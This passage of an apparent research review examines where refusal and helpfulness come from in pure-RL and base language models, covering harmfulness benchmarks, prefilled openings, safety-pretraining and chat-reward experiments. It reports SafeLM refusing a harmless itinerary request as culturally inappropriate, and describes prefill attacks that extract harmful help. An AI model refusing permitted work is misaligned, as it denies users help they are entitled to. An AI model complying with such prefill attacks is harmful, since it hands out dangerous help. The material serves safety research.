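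SORRY-Bench's own judge agrees with Haiku about the General version, rating it as fulfilling 89.0% of requests, compared with 55.4% for the base model. There is therefore reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the General version is more harmful than its base model. Whether the Math version is more or less harmful than its base model depends on the judge and the benchmark.

### Whether a lower score means more refusals

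The IF version has the most striking scores. It comes close to the final Think model on SORRY-Bench and does slightly better than it on AILuminate. If the IF version scored well by declining harmful requests, that would be strong evidence that harmlessness can emerge without refusal examples. But it might instead have scored well by writing replies that satisfy formal requirements and contain little of substance.

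Another result from Latif and colleagues suggests that some of the improvement may not be refusal. According to SORRY-Bench's judge, the IF version fulfils 18.1% of harmful requests, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 17.0%. It would be surprising if a small model with no known safety training declined as reliably as a commercial assistant. Haiku's scores are further apart, at 10.3% for the IF version and 3.4% for GPT-5.5.

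A model's harmfulness score can fall even when the model has not become safer. Latif and colleagues took the Instruct version of Olmo 3 after SFT and raised the sampling temperature until its text became incoherent. At a temperature of 1.0, SORRY-Bench's judge found that the model fulfilled 15.6% of harmful requests. The figure fell to zero at 1.6 because the output had degenerated, while the rate at which Haiku judged the model unsafe rose from 3.4% to 5.7%.

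A model can also fail to reach a final answer. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that was not trained by pure RL, reached one on only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts. Haiku judged 18.3% of those answers unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though the model would have refused no more requests. All the Olmo 3 versions answered every prompt, so their scores aren't affected, but a test of R1-Zero would have to account for unfinished responses because its reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

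To distinguish refusal from a failure to engage, testers usually give the same model harmless requests of similar difficulty. If it answers those well but declines the harmful ones, it is refusing. If it does badly on both, it is probably failing to engage. Latif and colleagues did not report such a test for the RL-Zero versions. Counting explicit refusals, as Kissane and colleagues did, would also help if the tester separates "I won't help with that" from "I don't understand the question". Without such tests, the low scores of the IF, Mix and Code versions show only that the models gave less help with harmful requests.

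The table covers only final answers. A pure RL model's reasoning is also visible, and a correctness reward wouldn't keep harmful detail out of it when the answer is harmless. Latif and colleagues define a stricter measure that counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is harmful, but they don't report it for the RL-Zero versions.

### Questions that have no answer

An assistant should also decline to answer when it doesn't know the answer or when the question leaves out essential information. None of the works discussed here reports how a pure RL model handles such questions.

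The reward gives some idea of what to expect, because it favors guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose R1-Zero writes 16 answers to a question it can't solve, all with the required tags. One is a lucky guess, 14 are wrong guesses and one admits that the model doesn't know. GRPO's formula gives the lucky guess an advantage of about +3.9, and the wrong guesses and the admission about −0.26 each. If no guess is right, every advantage is zero. Admitting ignorance therefore never scores higher than a wrong guess, and a guess is sometimes right. The incentive to guess is strongest on the multiple-choice questions in the training set, because a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time.

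This should make R1-Zero more likely to guess on questions like those in its training. The habit is less certain to extend to questions with a missing premise, where careful reasoning might reveal the problem. A simple test would be to remove a necessary fact from some mathematics problems and give them to R1-Zero and V3-Base with the same template. The tester would have to read the responses closely, since Pythia and LLaMA 1 sometimes respond that they don't understand a request for reasons that have little to do with their knowledge.

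## Experiments that trace assistant behaviour to pretraining data

Base models refuse some harmful requests before any reinforcement learning, so at least part of that behaviour must come from pretraining. Researchers can look for its source by searching the pretraining text for writing that resembles an assistant's. They can also change the text, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

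### Assistant text in "raw" base models

The term "base model" implies nothing about the content of the training text, which can include thousands of conversations with chatbots.

DeepSeek acknowledges in the *Nature* supplement that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. V3-Base had therefore probably learned from some example conversations before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek does not say how many answers there were or whether they included refusals, greetings or statements such as "I am ChatGPT".

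The evidence for Qwen2.5 comes from how its models behave. Its base models readily answer questions without a prompt template, and adding R1-Zero's template made one of them far worse at mathematics. A model trained on ordinary web text should do better when the prompt signals that an answer comes next. This one did better without a signal, so its training text probably contained many questions followed directly by answers, as Liu and colleagues suspect.

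*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. When told simply to solve the problem step by step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH-500 problems and failed to give a final answer 8% of the time. With the same prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave no usable answer in 94% of its attempts. Neither study inspected Alibaba's data, so the explanation remains an inference.

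Olmo 3 offers more direct evidence because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training text. The last part of pretraining, called mid-training, uses a smaller, more selective mixture that includes chains of thought written by other models, among them Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. It also includes machine-written questions with answers and FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Wang and colleagues also found paragraphs beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI" in both the pretraining and mid-training text.

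Olmo 3's base model had therefore learned from instructions, worked reasoning and refusals before reinforcement learning began. The RL-Zero versions in the previous section skipped SFT, but a refusal by one of them is not evidence that harmlessness can arise without examples.

### The effect of two opening tokens

If the training text contains several kinds of answer, the first few words of a response may determine which kind the model produces. Wang and colleagues tested this by separating the probability of a response into two parts:

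p(opening, rest | prompt) = p(opening | prompt) × p(rest | prompt, opening)

The researchers supplied the opening of the response, a technique called prefilling, and let the base model write the rest. The model's weights stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the opening.

To choose an opening, they took the 20 that the base model was most likely to write on 30 mathematics problems. They sampled 16 responses to each problem after each opening and measured how far the final answers agreed. If p(a) is the share of responses that give answer a, then

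H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

H is 0 when all 16 responses agree and 1 when they divide equally between two answers. The researchers chose the opening with the lowest average H. This procedure doesn't use the correct answers, so it could not have fitted the opening to them. In a wider check of 500 openings on Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening came within 1.1 percentage points of the best.

That opening was a full stop and a blank line, which together form one token, followed by "Okay". The full stop completes the last sentence of the prompt. In one problem, the 834 students who take music are two-thirds of a school, and the task is to find the total number of students. When the researchers made the response begin with "Answer", the model immediately wrote the wrong answer, 1002. When they supplied the "Okay" opening, it restated the problem, worked through it and reached the correct answer, 1251.

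The table gives the percentage of problems Olmo-3-7B solved in a single attempt, averaged over 32 attempts. The last column is for the published RL-Zero Math version, with no opening supplied.

| Test | Base model | Base model with opening | After pure RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K, primary-school mathematics | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| HumanEval, programming | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
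| AMC 23, competition mathematics | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |

On the first three tests, the two opening tokens raised scores at least as much as reinforcement learning did. On AIME 2024, they recovered only about half of the gain from reinforcement learning. The opening therefore accounts for much of the improvement on problems the base model can solve, while reinforcement learning seems to have added something more on the hardest ones.

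Without help with the opening, the base model could already solve 94% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts. The opening made a successful approach more likely on any one attempt.

Extra length does not explain the gain. The "Okay" responses averaged 6,700 tokens, compared with 4,800, but some other openings produced responses about twice that long and scored below the unaided model. Ten openings built from random tokens scored between 27% and 47%. The blank line alone scored 77%, because the model nearly always wrote "Okay" after it.

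### How reinforcement learning changes the opening

Reinforcement learning could raise accuracy simply by making a good opening more common. Of Olmo-3-7B's unaided responses, 29% began with the blank line and were correct 71.6% of the time. Another 56% began with a single line break and were correct 24.8% of the time, and the other 15% were correct 45.6% of the time. Overall accuracy was therefore

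0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 ≈ 41.5

If every response began with the blank line and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise to about 72%, close to the score after pure RL. On the 340 problems where the model used both kinds of beginning, responses with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often, so their higher accuracy isn't only because the model used the blank line on easier problems.

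Wang and colleagues then trained the base model with GRPO for 300 steps on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. To see where else the model had changed, they gave the base and trained versions the same preceding text and compared their predictions for the next token:

D = Σ p_RL(v) log [p_RL(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is 0 when the two versions make identical predictions. D peaked at the first two positions of the response and stayed small afterwards.

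The researchers had one version write the opening and the other write the rest. This test is more informative because small differences can add up over thousands of tokens.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

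When the base model continued an opening written by the trained model, it did at least as well as the trained model itself. The 43.7% is harder to interpret. The opening in this test ended two tokens after the first blank line, and a base model that answers immediately may already have given its answer by then, leaving the trained model little to improve.

Another run gave the model the opening of each response from the start of reinforcement learning. Accuracy was high from the beginning and further training added little, so the run without a supplied opening had mostly taught the model how to begin its responses. R1-Zero trained for far longer and gained much more on AIME, so better openings probably don't explain all of its improvement.

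The change in opening also made the model use the first person more often. About 65% of the base model's responses contained a first-person word such as "I" or "me", compared with 99% after pure RL. Supplying the "Okay" opening alone raised the figure to 100%. When responses began with "To", as in "To solve this", 36% contained a first-person word, and phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 5% of responses instead of 97%. The reward did not depend on voice, so the first person probably spread because it came with an opening that led to correct answers.

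R1-Zero, by contrast, tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. Differences in pretraining text could explain this, since the traces that Olmo 3 learned from often sound like one person thinking aloud. Nobody has run the same analysis on V3-Base, so the link is only plausible.

### A habit tied to the prompt

The trained models did not use their new opening reliably under a different prompt. The RL-Zero Math version of Olmo-3-7B scored 75.0% on MATH-500 with its training prompt but 52.8% with one that asked for the final answer in a box. Supplying the opening raised the boxed-prompt score to 77.5%. On the much easier GSM8K problems, the model scored 6.3% with the boxed prompt and 71.7% when the opening was supplied. The larger Olmo-3-32B's score on MATH-500 fell from 89.7% to 54.3% when the prompt changed and rose to 92.4% with the opening.

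These models had evidently learned to begin their answers well after one particular prompt, rather than after mathematics problems in general. R1-Zero was also trained with a single template, though on many more kinds of question, so a tester who uses a different template may see behaviour that its reinforcement learning had little effect on. This is a problem for informal reports of R1-Zero's behaviour, which seldom name the template.

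### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Wang and colleagues counted 148,607 reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training text, and about 83% of them open with "Okay". The model may have learned from these traces that "Okay" comes before careful reasoning. This frequency alone does not prove it, because the word might encourage reasoning for another reason, such as its conversational tone.

To test the explanation, the researchers took Olmo-3-7B as it was after ordinary pretraining and repeated mid-training with a mixture of 10 billion tokens, one-tenth of the usual amount. They trained one copy on the original text and another on the same text with every "okay" changed to "chicken". For a third copy, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a set of short questions and answers. All three copies had the same training settings,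 document order and random seed.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with no opening supplied, and with each word supplied after the blank line.

| Mid-training text | No opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" changed to "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Same change, with "Okay," also replacing "Question:" | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

After training on the original text, the model responded to "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. After training on the edited text, it followed "Chicken" with a solution to the problem it had been given. It still used the word to mean a bird or food in ordinary sentences.

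This supports a causal claim because the researchers changed only the text. "Chicken" has no meaning that would help solve an equation, so its effect must have come from the passages it appeared in. The third copy gave the converse result. When "Okay" introduced short questions in the text, the model followed it with an unrelated question and stopped solving the problem.

Supplying "Okay" as the opening still improved accuracy in the second copy, even though the edit had removed the word from the mid-training data. The researchers note that it also improved accuracy before mid-training, so ordinary pretraining must have produced part of the effect. The edit did make the model very unlikely to write "Okay" on its own. Both edited copies also became more accurate without a supplied opening. The researchers link this to changes in how those models begin, but do not fully explain it. "Hmm" opens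 only 13 of the traces, yet it worked about as well as "Okay". A model can apparently learn from related passages, or from earlier pretraining, that a word introduces reasoning.

The result held when the researchers repeated the edit on the full 100 billion tokens. Accuracy after "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with about 18% for the unedited model. They saw the same pattern when they changed "alright" to "duck", and when they edited the data for a different model, SmolLM3-3B. Reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of SmolLM3's training tokens, and the edit changed about 1,500 openings among 1.7 million documents, but accuracy after "Chicken" still rose from 1.1% to 11.7%. Text that is rare in the corpus can therefore measurably influence a model, so the chatbot answers that DeepSeek accidentally collected could matter even if they were a tiny share of V3-Base's data.

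Editing the training data can also change how well an instruction works. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text and retrained Olmo-3-7B. Accuracy after the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, slightly above the 14.9% for "Think step by step". When a base model appears to follow an instruction, it may therefore sometimes be using a learned association between a phrase and a style of answer. The result covers only one stock phrase, and such an association would not explain how a model follows a new combination of instructions.

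### The same opening and harmful requests

Wang and colleagues also tried openings with the base version of Olmo-3-7B on XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. A classifier checked each response for refusal and for harmful content.

When the response began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse everything, including harmless requests such as how to stop a Python process. The "Okay" opening from the mathematics experiments made it more selective, much like the Instruct version and the Think version after SFT. With this opening, the model often considered the request before replying, and in one case described it as "a serious and illegal question". Its responses to harmful requests were harmful 0.2% of the time. With another opening that looks very similar, the figure was 42.4%, and in the example given, the model went straight into instructions.

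Pure RL training on mathematics made the first of these openings more common. If the trained model also began its replies to harmful requests that way, it would stop to think and could use what it had learned about harm in pretraining. Rewarding correct answers would then have made the model somewhat less harmful, even though it never trained on a harmful request. Reinforcement learning could also make another model more harmful, if that model's correct answers happened to follow an opening that leads to compliance.

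The experiment does not show that either effect occurs. Wang and colleagues did not test a pure RL model on XSTest, and they measured the rise from 0.14 to 0.65 only on mathematics problems. The opening did not transfer well even between two mathematics prompts, so it may transfer poorly to a request for help with a crime. The blank line alone works as well as the full opening in mathematics but has a different effect on refusal, so an opening's success in one area is a poor guide to its effect in another.

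Latif and colleagues' results for the published Math version of Olmo 3 7B suggest that the side effect is small. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39% of the SORRY-Bench requests, and the Math version to 35.1%. If the Math version had begun 65% of its replies with the careful opening, those replies had been as harmless as on XSTest, and the rest had been as harmful as the base model's, its unsafe rate would have been about 14%. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks, judges and prompts differ, but the comparison does not suggest that the opening carried over strongly. A proper test would record how the Math version begins its replies to harmful requests, under both its training prompt and a chat template.

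The experiment is also weaker evidence about where refusal comes from than the "chicken" experiment is about where reasoning comes from. After "I'm sorry", the base model's activations became more similar to those that refusal passages in its training data produce. This similarity is only a correlation, and the two similar openings shifted the activations towards reasoning traces in much the same way despite their very different rates of harm. Wang and colleagues did not remove the refusal passages and retrain the model. Doing so would show whether its refusals depend on those passages or on more general writing about crime and danger.

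### Models without a useful opening

None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy much. It scored 0.5% on MATH-500 without an opening and 2.0% with the "Okay" opening. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7% without an opening, and every opening they tested lowered that score. The "Okay" opening also reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, by 3 percentage points under one prompt and 12 under another.

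These failures fit the view that an opening works only if the training data associates it with something suitable. They also limit how far the finding extends, because Zeng and colleagues improved Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics by pure RL training. Reinforcement learning must therefore be able to work in some other way, unless the model learned to use an opening that nobody has tried.

V3-Base could resemble either model. It already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before reinforcement learning, so its pretraining text evidently included some reflective writing. But DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text, whereas the mid-training data for Olmo 3 paired "Okay" with reasoning more than 100,000 times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may make their effects unusually strong. R1-Zero also had to put its reasoning inside tags, which could matter because in SmolLM3 the effect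 of "Okay" depended on whether it followed a blank line or an opening tag. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with V3-Base and R1-Zero's own template to find out how much the opening affected R1-Zero.

### Putting safety text into pretraining

Other researchers have added text to pretraining data to try to make the model safer, which tests whether next-token prediction alone can make a base model less harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divided web documents into passages of up to 100 words and used a small classifier to judge each one. The researchers then inserted short notes after passages, marking them as safe or unsafe and giving the type of harm for unsafe ones. They also added the end-of-document marker to unsafe notes so that the model would learn to stop writing there.

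Models with 1.7 billion parameters were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The base models were then tested on harmful requests rewritten as unfinished passages for them to complete. The attack success rate was 9.89% for a model trained on the plain text and 2.92% for one trained with safety notes. A third model, whose notes also contained a short hint connecting one passage to the next, scored 1.01%.

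The researchers trained these models separately and tested them without any prior training on example conversations. The result is good evidence that pretraining text can reduce harmful output without SFT or a safety reward. It is less clear that the models learned anything like refusal. They learned to label a dangerous passage and stop, which protects the user without explaining why the text ended. The plain model's rate of harmful output was also low, perhaps because the source text had been filtered and a small model often writes nothing useful.

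The benefit disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on example responses with and without safety notes, then attacked them by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful reply. The table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful help.

| Safety notes in pretraining | Safety notes in SFT | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
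| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Safety notes in pretraining helped only if later training continued to use them. Pure RL might preserve the habit of writing notes better than SFT did here, because it reinforces the model's own responses instead of replacing them with text that lacks the notes. If a model wrote safety notes while solving mathematics problems, and they did not affect its accuracy, the reward would not penalise them. Nobody has reported an experiment that tests this.

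Removing harmful text from pretraining data is not enough to prevent a model from learning how to cause harm. Li and colleagues showed this with a small set of invented drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that began with a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it, but kept statements that began with a drug and named its effects. A model that learns drug B causes heart failure can then work out to name drug B when asked how to cause heart failure. After safety fine-tuning, the model refused direct requests for such information, but still gave it 30.6% of the time when supplied with the start of a reply. Removing all mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated the problem, but reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

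In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added refusals to the pretraining text. They used a language model to turn harmful web pages into dialogues in which a User asks for something harmful and an Assistant politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often changed the speakers' labels to personal names or roles such as student and teacher, so that what the model learned would not depend on the word "Assistant". They also rewrote the dialogues as articles on ethics, and rewrote other harmful pages to explain the dangers described in them.

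The safety-pretrained models had an attack success rate of 8.4%, compared with 38.8% for models trained without the safety measures. Those measures included data filtering and tags on harmful passages as well as refusal dialogues, so the difference can't be attributed to the dialogues alone. A model pretrained on such dialogues can still be called a "base model". A developer could train it further using only RL and truthfully say that it had used no SFT, even though the model had learned from many written refusals.

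SafeLM, the finished model from this project, sometimes refuses harmless requests. In Li and colleagues' tests, it declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style without commas, giving as one reason that the style was culturally inappropriate. It scored 13.1 on IF-Eval, compared with 27.4 for their ordinary model, and they attribute the lower score to such refusals. SafeLM also had further training after pretraining, so the refusal dialogues may not be the only cause.

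## Experiments that reward helpfulness and harmlessness directly

R1-Zero was trained without example conversations or a reward for helpful or harmless replies, and either omission could explain its weak scores on chat tests. Some researchers have separated the two by skipping SFT and rewarding a base model for good replies to ordinary requests.

### Chat training without example conversations

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 prompts, mostly real requests that people had typed into a chatbot, with no example replies. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training lasted 120 steps and produced about 60,000 responses, compared with roughly 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

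The reward model, called Skywork, had learned from human judgements of which response was better. Such models usually give each response a number r, fitted so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance rises to 88%. The score can reflect clarity, tone and completeness, none of which affected R1-Zero's reward.

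The prompt template was close to R1-Zero's. It described a User and an Assistant who plans a response before giving it. For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version of each model that replied without planning. The reward model scored only the reply for both versions.

### Scores before and after

The table shows five of the tests. WildBench has 1,024 user requests, and a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 on a scale from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). The creative writing test scores story chapters out of 100. The AlpacaEval judge was GPT-4o instead of the usual GPT-4, and ArenaHard v2 is a newer version of ArenaHard, so neither column is comparable with DeepSeek's figures. The "official" models are the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba released.

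| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard v2 | Creative writing | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | −88.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 31.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama, RL without thinking | −4.8 | 29.8 | 4.5 | 47.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama, RL with thinking | 7.2 | 34.0 | 5.6 | 49.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama, official | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen base | −68.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 36.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen, RL without thinking | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 16.0 |
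| Qwen, RL with thinking | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, official | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 | 28.2 |

On the three chat tests, both thinking models match or beat the official versions. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Meta's training used more than 25 million examples. A base model can therefore learn to write replies that judges like without seeing example conversations during this stage. Most of the gain came without thinking, and adding thinking raised the average of the three chat scores by only about 6 points.

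Some of the improvement must reflect ability the base model already had, as it did when Mistral-Small-24B's MMLU score rose after mathematics training. Under the thinking template, the Llama base model scored 26.5 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. After training on chat requests, it scored 56.2. The base model's chat scores probably also understated what it could do.

The result also depended on the algorithm. With Proximal Policy Optimization, Llama did nearly as well as with GRPO, but Qwen's AlpacaEval score reached only 5.9. With Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, Llama scored just 4.5. Bhaskar and colleagues generated those pairs with the model before training. A base model's first responses may all be poor, and this setup never trained the model on the better responses it produced as it improved.

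### Reward alone, examples alone, and both

Bhaskar and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on about 6,000 example responses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a written plan, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. This lets readers compare the effects of examples and reward. The table gives the thinking versions' average on the three chat tests and their creative writing score.

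| Training | Llama, chat | Llama, creative writing | Qwen, chat | Qwen, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28.7 | 31.8 | −20.8 | 36.7 |
| Examples only | 11.5 | 75.1 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| Reward only | 15.6 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 54.0 |
| Examples, then reward | 35.4 | 80.9 | 34.7 | 65.7 |

For chat, training with the reward alone improved both models more than training on the examples alone, and combining the two worked best. For creative writing, the examples mattered much more. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model already produces, while Gemini's examples contained better writing than the model would normally produce. A larger set of prompts or a longer run might narrow the difference.

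These results suggest that what R1-Zero's reward measured explains much of its low AlpacaEval score. They don't show that example conversations are unnecessary, since 6,000 of them raised Llama's final chat average by 20 points.

### The effect of mathematics training on chat

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Zeng and colleagues had trained by pure RL on mathematics. Their own models scored higher, which they present as evidence that reasoning learned from mathematics generalizes poorly to chat. Comparing the math-trained model with its base model gives a different impression.

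The mathematics-trained model scored 4.9 on WildBench, compared with −68.4 for the base model and 22.2 for the model trained with thinking on chat requests. On AlpacaEval it scored 35.4, close to the 37.1 of Alibaba's official chat model. In creative writing it scored 53.2, nearly the same as the 54.0 achieved with the chat reward. Averaged over the three chat tests, mathematics training appears to have produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the chat reward did.

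The prompt template could account for some of this. If Bhaskar and colleagues tested the trained model with its training prompt, which called it a helpful assistant, the trained model had a cue that the base model lacked.

A separate experiment supports the idea that mathematics training mainly teaches a base model to answer. Bhaskar and colleagues took a Llama model that had already learned from the Gemini examples and trained it on mathematics alone. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.7 to 28.5 and its WildBench score from −1.6 to −1.8. This may also explain why the judged scores of DeepSeek's Dev1 showed no consistent change after reasoning training. R1-Zero started without examples, so it had more to gain.

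### Rewards for following exact instructions

Training with the reward model did not improve the base models' ability to follow exact instructions. On IFBench, the thinking versions gained about one point and the non-thinking versions lost about one. With 294 prompts, changes this small could easily be due to chance. Both official chat models scored well above the trained models.

Preference rewards can make a model worse at following instructions. Llama's thinking version scored 56.0 on IF-Eval after training on the Gemini examples, but 36.4 after reinforcement learning with the reward model. Qwen's score fell from 56.4 to 46.8. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has difficulty judging whether a response obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". It may score a vivid description of Kyoto with a few commas higher than a flat one without any, and training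 then favours the vivid one.

Using a program to check whether responses follow the instructions avoids this problem. In the experiment from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* described earlier, the same Llama base model scored 88.2 on IF-Eval when a program rewarded it for meeting constraints. Being judged helpful and following instructions exactly are evidently separate skills, and a base model learns the one that the reward targets.

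*Olmo 3* describes further runs of this kind. The Allen Institute trained its 7-billion-parameter base model separately on mathematics, code and precise instruction following, and also on a mixture that added general chat. During the instruction-following run, the reward on the training prompts rose substantially, so the model learned the task it practised. The report gives no separate test scores for this run, so it does not show how well the model follows unfamiliar instructions.

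The mixed run improved in every area, but less in each than the run trained on that area alone. This may be because each area had a smaller share of the training, or because the tasks call for different habits, such as long working for a competition problem and a direct reply to a casual request. The run can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that adding assistant tasks to reasoning training somewhat reduces the gains in reasoning unless the developer trains for longer.

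The institute also ran a control with random rewards. No benchmark scores improved, and some got worse. This makes it less likely that merely running reinforcement learning on Olmo 3's base model draws out hidden abilities, at least on the benchmarks tested. However, the runs with meaningful rewards built on a model that had already been trained on instruction data during mid-training.

### Example responses inside the reward

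Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, used example responses to compute the reward instead of having the model imitate them word for word. They took 100,000 prompts from each of two instruction datasets, along with what they call "human-labeled" responses. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt. A separate network, the embedding model, turned each answer y and the reference response y* into vectors E(y) and E(y*) that represent their meaning. The reward was the cosine similarity

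r = E(y) · E(y*) / (‖E(y)‖ × ‖E(y*)‖)

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. An answer can therefore score well with quite different wording from the reference, as long as its content is similar.

Trained on one of the datasets, Qwen2.5-7B won 26.34% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the similarity reward and 21.01% with ordinary SFT. SFT followed by training with the reward gave 30.73%. Training with the reward also damaged existing knowledge less than SFT did. On the other dataset, SFT lowered Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 33.0 to 23.1, while training with the reward left it between 32.7 and 34.2.

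It is not entirely clear that the models were base models. Wang and colleagues repeatedly call them that, but also say they "adopted" the instruction-tuned variants for consistent prompt formatting. This most likely means they borrowed those models' templates. Llama solved 14% of a set of competition mathematics problems before training, while Bhaskar and colleagues measured 45.2% for Meta's official chat model on a selection from the same collection. The gap supports this reading only weakly, because the two groups used different test procedures.

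The experiment mainly shows that a model can learn from examples without copying their exact words. Even if the models were base models, it does not show what a reward can do without example responses, because every reward depends on one. The model gets a higher reward for declining if the reference response is a refusal, and for explaining if the reference is a friendly explanation.

The similarity score can also miss text, because the smaller of the two embedding models reads only the first 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for long repeated passages as a precaution, although they say training was stable without it.

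Bhaskar and colleagues tested models trained with a cruder reward of this type, called BLEUBERI, which measures how many word sequences a response shares with a reference. Training the same two base models with it gave AlpacaEval scores of 17.4 for Llama and 29.5 for Qwen, compared with 34.0 and 54.0 with the reward model. Access to a reference response is evidently less useful than a good judgement of quality, at least on a benchmark judged by a language model.

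### Whether the reward brings assistant norms with it

One could object that the researchers removed example conversations from one part of training but reintroduced them through the reward model. A reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons between responses, often written by assistants, and learns which qualities people prefer. Training a base model to score well with it could therefore teach the same norms indirectly. The claim that about 7,500 prompts can replace 25 million examples does not count the human judgements used to train the reward model.

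Much of a model's final helpfulness appears to depend on what the reward model has learned to recognize. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their training on the Llama model that had learned from Gemini's examples, changing only the reward model. The Llama model's chat average rose from 11.5 before this training to 14.8 with a weak reward model called ArmoRM, 35.4 with the original Skywork model and 39.0 with a newer version of Skywork.

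The objection is weaker as an explanation of where the replies come from. A reward model only scores responses. If all eight responses to "hello" continue as a web page, it can only give the least unsuitable page the highest score. The base model has to produce a greeting before training can make greetings common, so the behaviour comes from pretraining and the reward model selects it. The same limit applies to identity, since a preference score cannot teach a model its name unless the name appears in one of its responses.

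Another reason for doubt is that Zeng and colleagues' Qwen model, trained on mathematics with a reward that used no preference judgements, came close to Alibaba's chat model on AlpacaEval. Unless the template explains most of that result, much of a Qwen model's helpfulness does not depend on norms from a reward model.

The objection hardly applies to the reward when a program can check whether the model followed an instruction. A program that counts commas isn't trained on an assistant's writing and doesn't score tone. People still chose which constraints to reward, and the prompts are the kind of request an assistant receives, but neither shows the model how to reply. The high IF-Eval scores are therefore good evidence that reward alone can teach a model to follow checkable instructions, which is a narrow part of being helpful.

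The base models may still have learned from instructions and replies in pretraining. A cleaner experiment would apply the same checks to an older model such as LLaMA 1, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. If that model learned to follow constraints about as well, recent assistant text could not be the main source of the skill.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful and safe

DeepSeek used both examples and rewards for R1. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the last stage of reinforcement learning combined three rewards:

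total reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

DeepSeek used the same kind of rule-based reward for reasoning as it had for R1-Zero. For general requests, it trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected pairs of responses to requests that did not involve reasoning problems. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order so that position would not bias the result. DeepSeek averaged the four scores and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, because a reward model can otherwise learn to favour long replies. The reward model scored only the final summary of a response, not the reasoning.

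The objection about borrowed norms applies strongly here. V3 had been through full assistant training, and its judgements defined what counted as helpful. R1 therefore picked up V3's preferences through the reward as well as from the V3 examples it had trained on.

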